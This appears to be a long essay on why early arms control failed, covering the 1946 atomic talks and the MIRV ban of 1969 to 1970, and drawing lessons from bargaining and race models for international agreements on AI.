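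An official committee then advised President Truman to tell the Soviets about the bomb and perhaps suggest later talks. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, recounts that a Soviet agent sent Moscow a British report on the bomb's feasibility in October 1941.

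### Ten months without talks

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin made the Soviet bomb programme, until then a fairly small research effort, his country's highest priority.

On 11 September Stimson urged Truman to approach Moscow directly (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*). He suggested that the United States offer to stop making and improving bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs, provided that none of the three would use one unless all agreed. Stimson feared that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would embitter relations, perhaps permanently. He expected the Soviets to have a bomb in four to twenty years, and thought the exact date mattered much less than whether they would be willing partners by then.

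Stimson had changed his mind quickly. In July he had advised Truman to go slowly and look for ways to use the American lead to change the Soviet political system. His new proposal didn't mention inspection, which was a serious gap. Under a freeze, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, and the Soviets would have had to trust them not to build one.

Truman chose to work through the United Nations. In December 1945 the Soviets agreed in Moscow to a UN commission on atomic energy, but insisted that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto. Holloway says the Moscow discussion was essentially about scheduling, and that the two governments had no substantive talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946. Meanwhile, relations worsened. In February and March 1946 alone, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviets missed a deadline to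 withdraw their troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to plan for international control. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and guided largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished their report in March. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* shows that they rejected a ban on atomic weapons, whether or not it relied on inspection. If states ran their own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was for, and a state could convert a lawful plant to make weapons.

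The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world and run all the plants that could contribute to a bomb. States could have power stations, which the authority would license, inspect and supply with fuel. This would have made cheating easier to recognise, because anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

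The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. The authority would also do its own weapons research, since inspectors who fell behind might not recognise a new threat.

Two of the technical assumptions turned out to be wrong. The consultants thought the authority could treat fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which is impossible. They also thought uranium was scarce, but Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s prospectors had found too much of it for control of the mines to work. So signing the agreement in time would not have been enough to keep it working. Barnett's plan for AI chips has a similar weakness, since the same training run needs fewer chips each year.

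### Inspection first or disarmament first

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, as his negotiator. Baruch presented a tougher version of the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a different plan five days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | International ownership of uranium and dangerous plants | International control of dangerous plants, with mining left to private industry | A ban on making, holding or using atomic weapons |
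| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of several stages | At the end, once controls work | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for violations | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto | Under each state's own laws |

Whichever step came first, one side would be exposed. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States could go on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only their scientific progress and their uranium to bargain with, and would have to reveal both at the start. The Americans could then leave the talks, knowing much more about what to bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a hidden American veto.

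The sequence Gromyko proposed was just as bad for Washington. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviets were not building some in secret. They were also bringing their troops home and counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Neither side could guarantee that the other would keep its promise once the balance of power had changed.

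Baruch concentrated on abolishing the veto over punishments. His critics thought this was pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond with force whether or not it vetoed a resolution. On 31 December the commission approved his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals never took effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

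### The evidence that delay did harm

Hiroshima seems to have made Stalin harder to deal with. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says Stalin saw the bombing as partly an attempt to intimidate him and thought any concession would show that intimidation worked. If so, Stimson's approach would already have come late, whereas Bohr had asked for talks before the bombing. Holloway thinks Truman should have spoken frankly at Potsdam, and that the bomb might then have done less harm to US-Soviet relations.

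Speaking frankly would have told the Soviets little that their spies had not already reported. In any case, six days after Hiroshima the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The United States thus gave the Soviet Union useful technical information without getting negotiations in return.

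In 1948 Oppenheimer also blamed the United States for relying on the UN instead of negotiating directly with Soviet leaders at the highest level. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American officials had given up hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and were negotiating for propaganda purposes.

Many officials saw no need to hurry because they overestimated how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected it to take twenty years. As late as 1948, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* The Soviets needed four years from Hiroshima, close to what Bush and Conant had estimated in 1944.

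### The evidence that Stalin would have refused

Holloway held much the same view as Bohr when he began *Stalin and the Bomb*, but had changed his mind by the time he finished. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him, and might have taken an early announcement as a threat. He finds it very hard to imagine Stalin, or Truman, seeing the bomb as a common danger that called for cooperation.

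Some documents from Stalin's archive seem to suggest that the Soviets were open to a deal. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed two days later. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this doesn't mean either man wanted an agreement. A reasonable-looking counter-offer denied the Americans a political victory while Soviet scientists kept building the bomb.

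Soviet diplomats were more candid in private. In October 1946 one told an aide to Baruch that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. His recollection would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits what Stalin did in August 1945.

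Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Better American policymaking would probably not have changed the result. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival, and many American officials wanted to keep the bomb anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, much less rivalry over Europe and Asia, or rough equality in atomic and conventional forces.

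This argument is convincing about a treaty to give up the bomb, but it is weaker as a case against trying early, because a small chance can be worth taking if the attempt carries little risk. Suppose, for illustration, that talks had a 5 per cent chance of success in 1944 and a 1 per cent chance in 1946. Failure would have been likely at either date, but waiting would still have removed most of the chance of success. The attempt did carry some risks. Stimson admitted that approaching the Soviets might help them build a bomb a little sooner, and serious negotiations could have revealed how few bombs the Americans had.

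### The same deadline as an argument for war

Some people who saw the American monopoly running out wanted to use or threaten force while it lasted. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. One listener recalled him saying in a speech that only an American nuclear attack could prevent a far worse war later. In 1947 James Forrestal, the defence secretary, called the years of monopoly "our years of opportunity".

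The United States never tried to preserve its atomic monopoly by force. Its public was tired of war, it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners had great difficulty finding targets. But the generals who favored force and Niels Bohr, who favored cooperation, both thought time was short, so having little time to act is not in itself an argument for cooperation.

### What one case can show about AI

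Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing lessons mainly from the outcome, since this is a single case and one large shock could have changed the result. They also had much better sources on American decisions than on Soviet ones. The failure of 1946 is therefore not reliable evidence of how often early agreements fail, but it is better evidence of how governments behave in such a situation. For example, it shows that officials in a country with a monopoly can seriously consider giving it up and still design an offer their rival has good reason to refuse.

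The two authors also list differences between the bomb and AI, most of which make AI harder to control. States paid for and ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies do most AI development. AI is already a major part of the economy, while atomic energy had little proven commercial value in the 1940s. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away, and controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts fewer industries than controlling AI's would. More warheads add little once a state can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, but AI has no obvious point where further progress stops being useful.

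People in 1945 had also just lived through a catastrophic war and seen what the bomb did to two cities. AI may cause no comparable disaster before governments have to decide, and its accident risks are less obvious and rest more on theory. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales interviewed, asks whether the world is now "in September 1945, for AI". By that month, the officials advising Truman agreed that the bomb was extraordinarily dangerous and argued mainly about what to do, whereas governments are still arguing about how dangerous AI is.

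A few of the differences favour an AI agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than in 1945, and that the powers and their publics knew more about one another. Both differences should make talks somewhat easier than they were for Baruch and Gromyko.

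## The failure to ban multiple-warhead missiles, 1967–1974

The atomic talks of 1946 may have had no chance at any date. Two decades later the United States and the Soviet Union faced another deadline, and this time officials could estimate when it would fall. American engineers were developing the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, a missile payload of several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Outsiders could watch the flight tests, but once testing ended they could not tell which missiles carried the new payload.

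### Why several warheads rewarded striking first

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile has a single warhead, the attacker must fire all 1,000 to destroy 500, leaving it with none and its victim with 500. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Each side would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

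Missile submarines would survive such an attack, so the victim could still retaliate. The change still worried officials, because the existing balance was fairly steady and neither side had much to gain by striking first. *NSSM-28 Report* (Smith, 1969), an interagency study for the White House, estimated that a nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans if the Soviets struck first and 110 million if the United States did.

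Gerard Smith, who sent the study, ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was to lead the American negotiators. In 1969 his agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviets could put eight warheads on their largest missile, the SS-9. Four hundred SS-9s could then fire 3,200 warheads at about 1,000 American Minuteman missiles.

The Pentagon argued that American MIRVs would make war less likely. The Soviets had begun building anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences around Moscow, and a missile that released several well-separated warheads could get through them. But neither country would need MIRVs for this purpose if both gave up missile defences. Pentagon officials also said that the American warheads were too small to threaten Soviet silos. According to the interagency study, though, new guidance systems would make the missiles significantly better at destroying silos.

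### Why the end of testing was the deadline

Radars and other instruments outside a country could observe a MIRV releasing its warheads one after another in flight, but they could not detect multiple warheads on a missile in its silo. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) explains that one silo might hold a single warhead or more than a dozen. To count them, an inspector would have to watch the owner remove the missile's shielding. The Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse to allow this, and the United States might too. Checks on AI chips have a similar weakness when a chip's work leaves no outward trace.

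A ban on testing would have avoided the problem, because neither military would rely on a weapon it had barely tested. As long as neither side had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, an absence of tests was good evidence that neither had deployed them. Once they had done enough testing, each side would have to assume that the other was deploying MIRVs and respond.

In October 1969 the House subcommittee reported no firm evidence that either country had reached this "point of no return", but warned that the opportunity was "fast slipping away". The American tests were due to end in June 1970. According to the interagency study, 14 of the 52 scheduled flights would be complete by 1 June 1969.

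The deadline was less exact than these dates suggest. Each government judged for itself how much testing was enough, and might accept less than its rival expected. The Soviets had been testing an SS-9 with three warheads that could not be aimed separately. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, said they might deploy a version of it after more work on the ground, without further flight tests. But he told the subcommittee that he knew nobody in the intelligence agencies who thought the Soviet tests were finished.

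A country determined to cheat could also have released only one warhead in a test, or hidden the others in a cloud of metal strips that confused radar. The subcommittee therefore wanted rules for all future missile launches as well as a ban. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was one of the ban's strongest opponents, but in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, Wheeler (1969) conceded that the United States could detect full-range Soviet tests if the Soviets kept to their usual methods. He thought it unlikely that the United States could find out how many deployed missiles carried MIRVs.

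### Two years of tests

The fullest account of the American decisions is Kieninger's archival study, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). In January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new kind of strategic weapon, which would have covered MIRVs. That summer President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and pressed him to begin talks. But Kosygin had no authority to bargain, and Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in missiles first.

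The Soviet Union agreed to talks in the summer of 1968. The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August, and the Soviets proposed that negotiations begin on 30 September. Then they invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin. Raymond Garthoff, an American official who worked on the preparations, later argued that Johnson would have been willing to propose a complete ban on both MIRVs and missile defences. If he was right, the Soviet Union did more than the United States to waste the earliest and best chance to ban MIRVs.

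Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. By June the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next twelve months. The interagency count of 14 also included tests of Poseidon, the submarine missile. Time reported that year that William Foster, who had run the arms control agency under Johnson, had warned that technical conditions favoured an agreement but would not for long.

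In April, Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, urged Nixon to propose an immediate halt to testing by both countries. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that a halt would limit his options. In the House, 113 members sponsored resolutions for a mutual freeze.

Smith went further with his "Stop-Where-We-Are" plan. Both countries would freeze their numbers of missile launchers, stop building missile defences, and neither test nor deploy MIRVs. Smith thought a halt to American MIRV tests was the only thing the Soviets might consider a fair return for ending their rapid missile construction. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* show that the intelligence agencies, with some military dissent, judged such a broad freeze the easiest agreement to check. Any activity would look suspicious because the rules would forbid nearly all of it.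 By Smith's figures, 79 per cent of America's land-based missiles would survive a first strike in 1978 under the freeze, and 44 per cent without any agreement.

Laurence Lynn, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, saw a drawback to a total freeze. Even a minor Soviet test would cause alarm, and the United States could not answer it without breaking the agreement. The Joint Chiefs objected to the whole idea of controlling technology. Smith replied that arms control would make no sense if governments accepted that objection.

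Wheeler also argued that a temporary halt might last for years without the protections of a treaty, and that the Soviets could drag out the talks while it held. In 1961 they had ended an informal pause in atmospheric nuclear tests without warning. He thought the Soviets would distrust an offer to stop if they had already concluded from American test flights that MIRVs worked.

According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon asked Wheeler in June 1969 why the United States should not stop testing for a year. Wheeler answered that the military could not yet be satisfied with its own MIRVs, while the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs. At the same meeting, Nixon called Smith's plan "a gimmick". In July he told Smith to explore Soviet intentions without presenting the full range of possible agreements, and he never let Smith propose "Stop-Where-We-Are"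 to the Soviets.

### Two offers that could not meet

Exploratory talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Nixon had forbidden his delegation to raise MIRVs, and the Soviets did not raise them either. Smith thought the Soviets might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to bring them up.

The White House had still not settled its position in March 1970. Spiers, a State Department official, argued in a memo to his superiors, *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970), that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. Later that month Nixon asked for four possible negotiating positions, only one of which banned MIRVs (State Department, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*). The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution from Brooke calling on both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

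The formal negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), began in April 1970, about two months before the American tests were due to end. Each side proposed a ban on terms that favored it.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American version of the ban would have let the United States, which had nearly finished its tests, keep making and storing MIRVs, while the Soviets could never test theirs. The Soviet version would have let the Soviets catch up through testing, and nobody could have verified its ban on production. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes Smith's later remark that a cynic might suspect the two governments of secretly cooperating to keep the weapon.

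*Special SALT BriefNotes*, a May 1972 account of the talks, blames Moscow. It describes the Soviet counter-offer as a rejection in effect, because the counter-offer left out testing, the easiest activity to check, and refused the inspections that a ban on production needed. Kieninger thinks the Americans designed their own offer to fail, and that Kissinger added the demand for inspections to satisfy Congress with a proposal that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read the American offer the same way, and Kissinger's memoirs partly support this view. Kissinger wrote that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture" of having favoured broad limits (Arms Control Wonk, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009).

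The inspections were probably unnecessary while tests could still be stopped. A presidential advisory committee on arms control, led by the banker and diplomat John McCloy, told Nixon in June 1970 that inspections would do little to increase confidence in a ban.

The United States finished its tests that summer, but the Soviets had not finished theirs. McCloy wrote to Nixon again on 1 December, after the Soviets had renewed their offer and apparently begun testing a true MIRV. He warned that the last chance to prevent its deployment was disappearing, and that it was not in America's interest "to wait to be sure". He proposed a temporary standstill, in which the Soviets would stop testing and the Americans would limit their deployment while the two governments explored a ban. This would have kept a ban possible while giving up little, since the United States could have resumed deployment promptly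 if the Soviets tested again. Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" about their offer and that he doubted it was serious, but he promised another review.

### SALT I and the warheads it left out

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements, together called SALT I. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites. A five-year Interim Agreement limited missile launchers, allowing the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and the United States 1,054. According to an official Defense Department history, SALT I limited neither MIRVs nor warheads. Either country could therefore multiply its warheads without building more silos.

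In mid-1969 the United States had 4,206 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union 1,505, including those on bombers, by the interagency study's count. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy put the totals under the new agreement at about 5,900 American and 3,700 Soviet warheads, assuming that the Soviets would not deploy MIRVs. The two counts may not cover exactly the same weapons, so they give only a rough idea of the growth.

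The Soviets began testing MIRVs in earnest in 1973 and deployed them in 1974. They then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force, which added to American fears of a "window of vulnerability" later in the decade. The arms-control scholar Michael Krepon writes in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that MIRVs eventually pushed the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000 warheads.

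The ABM Treaty had removed most of the official reason for MIRVs. In March 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the Senate that the United States would not deploy them if the Soviets had no missile defences. But the Pentagon also wanted MIRVs to hit more targets, and the treaty did not reduce that demand. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had told senators in 1969 that MIRVs were really a response to the number of targets, since simpler multiple warheads could already counter defences.

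In May 1973, Kissinger tried to recover the lost option by asking Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles for the rest of the Interim Agreement. The United States had already deployed its own MIRVs, and Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford provisionally agreed that each country could have up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, a limit too high to remove the threat to silos.

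### Whether the consequences were a surprise

Krepon argues that Kissinger and every other important participant knew that MIRVs would bring many more warheads, threaten land-based missiles and speed up the arms race. Kissinger told reporters on 3 December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully", but Krepon rejects the suggestion that officials had failed to foresee these effects.

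The documents mostly support Krepon. Smith told Nixon in June 1969 that MIRVs would leave both countries worse off in ten years. Kissinger himself sent Nixon a memo in July 1970 about the danger to American silos once the Soviets had MIRVs too. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, when an aide passed Kissinger a forecast for Nixon that month, he remarked that it was gloomy enough to make one wonder why the United States wanted an agreement at all. Nixon read the paper and called it "very thoughtful".

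Kieninger thinks Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviets would develop MIRVs. That error may have made the risk look more tolerable, but they refused to propose a workable ban because they wanted the weapon. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defence secretary, still defended MIRVs in 1985 as a fairly cheap way to respond. The delays of 1969 and 1970 happened partly because Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs, since slow negotiations let the tests continue.

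### Whether a ban could have passed

William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have overcome Pentagon opposition to both a MIRV ban and a strict limit on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

His doubt seems too strong in Washington's case. The Senate had voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution. McCloy's committee included a former secretary of state, a former commander of NATO forces and a future director of the CIA. Laird himself accepted in June 1969 that a ban was in America's interest, though he had changed his mind by September. Nixon would have had a bitter fight with the Joint Chiefs, but he was willing to anger conservatives over China.

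Hyland's doubt about Moscow is harder to answer. The Soviets had refused an American freeze in 1964 because they were behind, and in 1969 they were still behind in MIRVs. They never offered to stop flight tests, the one step that outsiders could check. But they twice proposed to ban production and deployment, and Smith's freeze would have spared them an expensive race in a technology where the Americans led. Kieninger concludes that nobody knows whether they would have accepted Smith's freeze. McCloy had told Nixon in 1970 that nobody could know until the United States made a precise offer.

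The United States would have risked little by making that offer in early 1969, because it had nearly three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and could have resumed its tests if the talks failed.

The loss lasted a long time but was not permanent. SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every missile of a type that had flown with MIRVs as if it carried them. This made it possible to limit MIRVs, but not to ban them, without looking inside the silos. The START treaty of 1991 let inspectors count warheads on deployed missiles, because Soviet leaders had come to accept inspections that Brezhnev would not. A second START treaty, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

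## Do AI agreements get harder to reach as power gaps between states grow?

The Soviet Union refused a missile freeze in 1964, when it was behind, and Richard Nixon refused to stop testing multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in 1969, when the United States was ahead. If unequal states usually bargain like this, rivals should agree on AI while the race is close, because a deal will become harder to reach as one of them pulls away. But a large power gap affects bargaining differently from a gap that is about to change, and the best-known theory of why such deals fail is about gaps that are about to change.

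### Why a coming shift in power can ruin a bargain

War is destructive, so two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes can't. A deal that would benefit both states fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

In an example with invented numbers, two states, A and B, are in dispute over something worth 100 a year for the next ten years. A war would cost each of them 50, and the winner would take everything. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning this year, but A is growing stronger, and from next year B's chance will be only 30 per cent.

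If B attacks now, it can expect 70 per cent of 1,000, minus 50, which is 650. A deal that gave B 70 a year would bring it 700. A would get 300, which is more than the 250 it could expect from a war, so both should sign. But next year A will be strong enough to demand new terms. B could then expect only 220 from fighting over the remaining nine years, so A would have no reason to give B more than that. Even if A gave B the whole 100 this year, B would end up with 320. So B attacks, although both states know the deal would have been better for them.

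Neither state has lied or misjudged the other. A would gladly bind itself to the original terms, but no court can enforce them.

The speed of the shift matters too. If B's chance of winning fell by two points a year, from 70 to 52 per cent, A could keep the peace by giving B 88 in the first year, 84 in the second and so on. If it fell to 52 per cent all at once, B could get at most 518 by waiting, so it would attack. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts also explain wars over things that themselves bring power, such as strategic territory. Advanced AI chips also bring power, so a state that sold them to a rival in return for a promise would make the rival stronger and the promise less reliable.

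Caring about the future makes the problem worse, as the political scientist Tingley points out. If the dispute in the example lasted only two years, B would get 100 by keeping the peace and 90 by fighting, so it would not attack.

In these models, the state in relative decline starts the war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that the rising state would rather wait and grow. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies the argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. A government that feared falling behind could also take milder steps, such as sabotage, or refuse to sign any agreement that relied on its rival's future goodwill.

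A large gap that stays the same does not cause this problem. If B's chance of winning had always been 30 per cent, it would have settled for about 30 a year, and A would have gained no new power to use in reopening the deal. Fearon also notes that a rising state may want to limit its own new strength to avoid being attacked. An AI treaty could limit both sides in this way. If neither trained more powerful models, the shift in power would not happen and neither would have to promise restraint afterwards, though each would need to check that the other had stopped.

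### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Oran Young, a scholar of international environmental rules, gave a different reason to negotiate early. In a 1989 article on how such rules come about, he argued that states agree more easily while none of them knows who will gain. He called this ignorance a "veil of uncertainty", a phrase he took from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan.

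Suppose a state values winning an AI race at 60, losing it at −80, and a cap on both sides, which preserves the status quo, at 0. If the state has an even chance of winning, racing has an expected value of −10, so it should accept the cap. Once it puts its chance above 57 per cent, it would rather race. If it valued losing at −600 instead, it would accept the cap until it was 91 per cent sure of winning. Uncertainty about who would win therefore helps agreement most when states fear defeat much more than they want victory.

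Uncertainty about who will win helps the two sides agree less if both are overconfident. Two rivals who each put their own chance of winning at 60 per cent will both refuse the cap, though at least one of them is wrong. Uncertainty also makes it harder to decide what to ban, because negotiators have to describe a technology that nobody has built yet.

### Races in which everyone shares the disaster

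*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens without an agreement, when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and the team chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a caution of 0.7, its AI works with 70 per cent probability and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams also have a level of enmity, and at the maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

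Knowing the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. When each team knows both capabilities, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by the enmity. So with maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 results in an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 in a 20 per cent chance.

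A wide gap therefore makes this race safer, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead. Wide gaps could still prevent agreements, but failing to agree may be less dangerous when the gap is wide.

Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck by adding a number for how decisive a small lead is. At a decisiveness of 1, a state that leads by 0.5 has a 62 per cent chance of winning, and at 10 it has a 99 per cent chance. They found that public knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race safer than private knowledge does, because states may discover that their capabilities are far apart and compete less. Public knowledge does more harm than good only in very decisive races, because states that discover their capabilities are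 close cut corners on safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American officials pressed ahead with the Manhattan Project partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got toward a bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests why hostility matters: a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader. A desperate laggard may have less to lose by using it.

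Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the moment when two equally strong states could each deploy artificial general intelligence. Tan assumes that a disaster would hurt both equally, whichever caused it. Suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and the winner takes a prize of 50. The table gives each state's expected payoff. I added the last column because in Tan's model a state can only lead or follow.

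| Damage from a disaster | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −35 | −50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −485 | −500 | 0 |

Deploying first is better than following by 15 in both rows. The damage doesn't affect the choice because each state suffers it either way. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. With damage of 100, this covers prizes between 20 and 120. With damage of 1,000, it extends to 1,020, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

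The pressure to go first increases when each state believes it is more careful than its rival. If a government thinks its own AI is 60 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, it gains a further 20 by going first if a disaster would do 100 in damage, and a further 200 if it would do 1,000. Because the gain grows with the damage, the governments most afraid of a disaster could be in the greatest hurry.

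The damage drops out of the calculation only because a state that holds back can't stop its rival from deploying just as unsafely. A treaty is meant to change that. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states decide before the race begins whether to join it. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of coming first. Together, the two models give a better argument for early talks than the power gap does, because equally matched states can also wait too long.

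Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. With damage of 100 and the other numbers above, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets about 45 per cent. But the winner would have to hand over that share after becoming far stronger than the loser, and promises of that kind fail in Fearon's model.

### How a dominant state can help

Other theorists think one very strong state makes cooperation easier. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the world economy needed a leading country willing to bear the cost of stabilising it, and later writers extended the idea to international rules in general. A dominant state can pay countries that join and punish those that refuse. It also gets a large enough share of the benefits to make the effort worthwhile.

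Paying a rival to stay out of an AI race is difficult. If the leader pays in one sum, the rival can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop once it is too far ahead for the rival to catch up. *The IAEA Solution* proposes that the leader instead share some of its technical discoveries if the rival gives up one kind of technology. The rival then stays close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards of winning are high, this works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A rival that is nearly level may prefer to try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share.

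Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shifted attention from keeping agreements to reaching them. Before states can enforce a deal, they have to choose one from many, and they disagree about which is best. If they expect to interact for a long time, they can punish cheating more easily, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will have to live with those terms for years. This is a reason to expect lasting rules to be harder to agree on, whereas on Young's reasoning they should be easier, because nobody can foresee their position in thirty years.

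In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He called this advantage "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive, but he expected the Soviets to tire of it first. A state that is ahead and expects its position to improve with time can therefore refuse a fair deal even if it trusts its rival to keep it. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that American leaders favoured arms control when they thought it could bring them an advantage.

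A real deadline can end this sort of delay. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American delegation's authority from Congress ran out. According to Fearon, deadlines that negotiators merely announced were largely useless. So an option that both sides can see expiring may be easier to use than one that seems permanent.

### Monitoring that doesn't help an enemy

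Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, doubt that fear of cheating explains why states make so few arms control deals, since a state can let inspectors in to prove it isn't cheating. But inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that they help an enemy attack. If no arrangement does both, the states won't agree, even though a deal would leave both better off.

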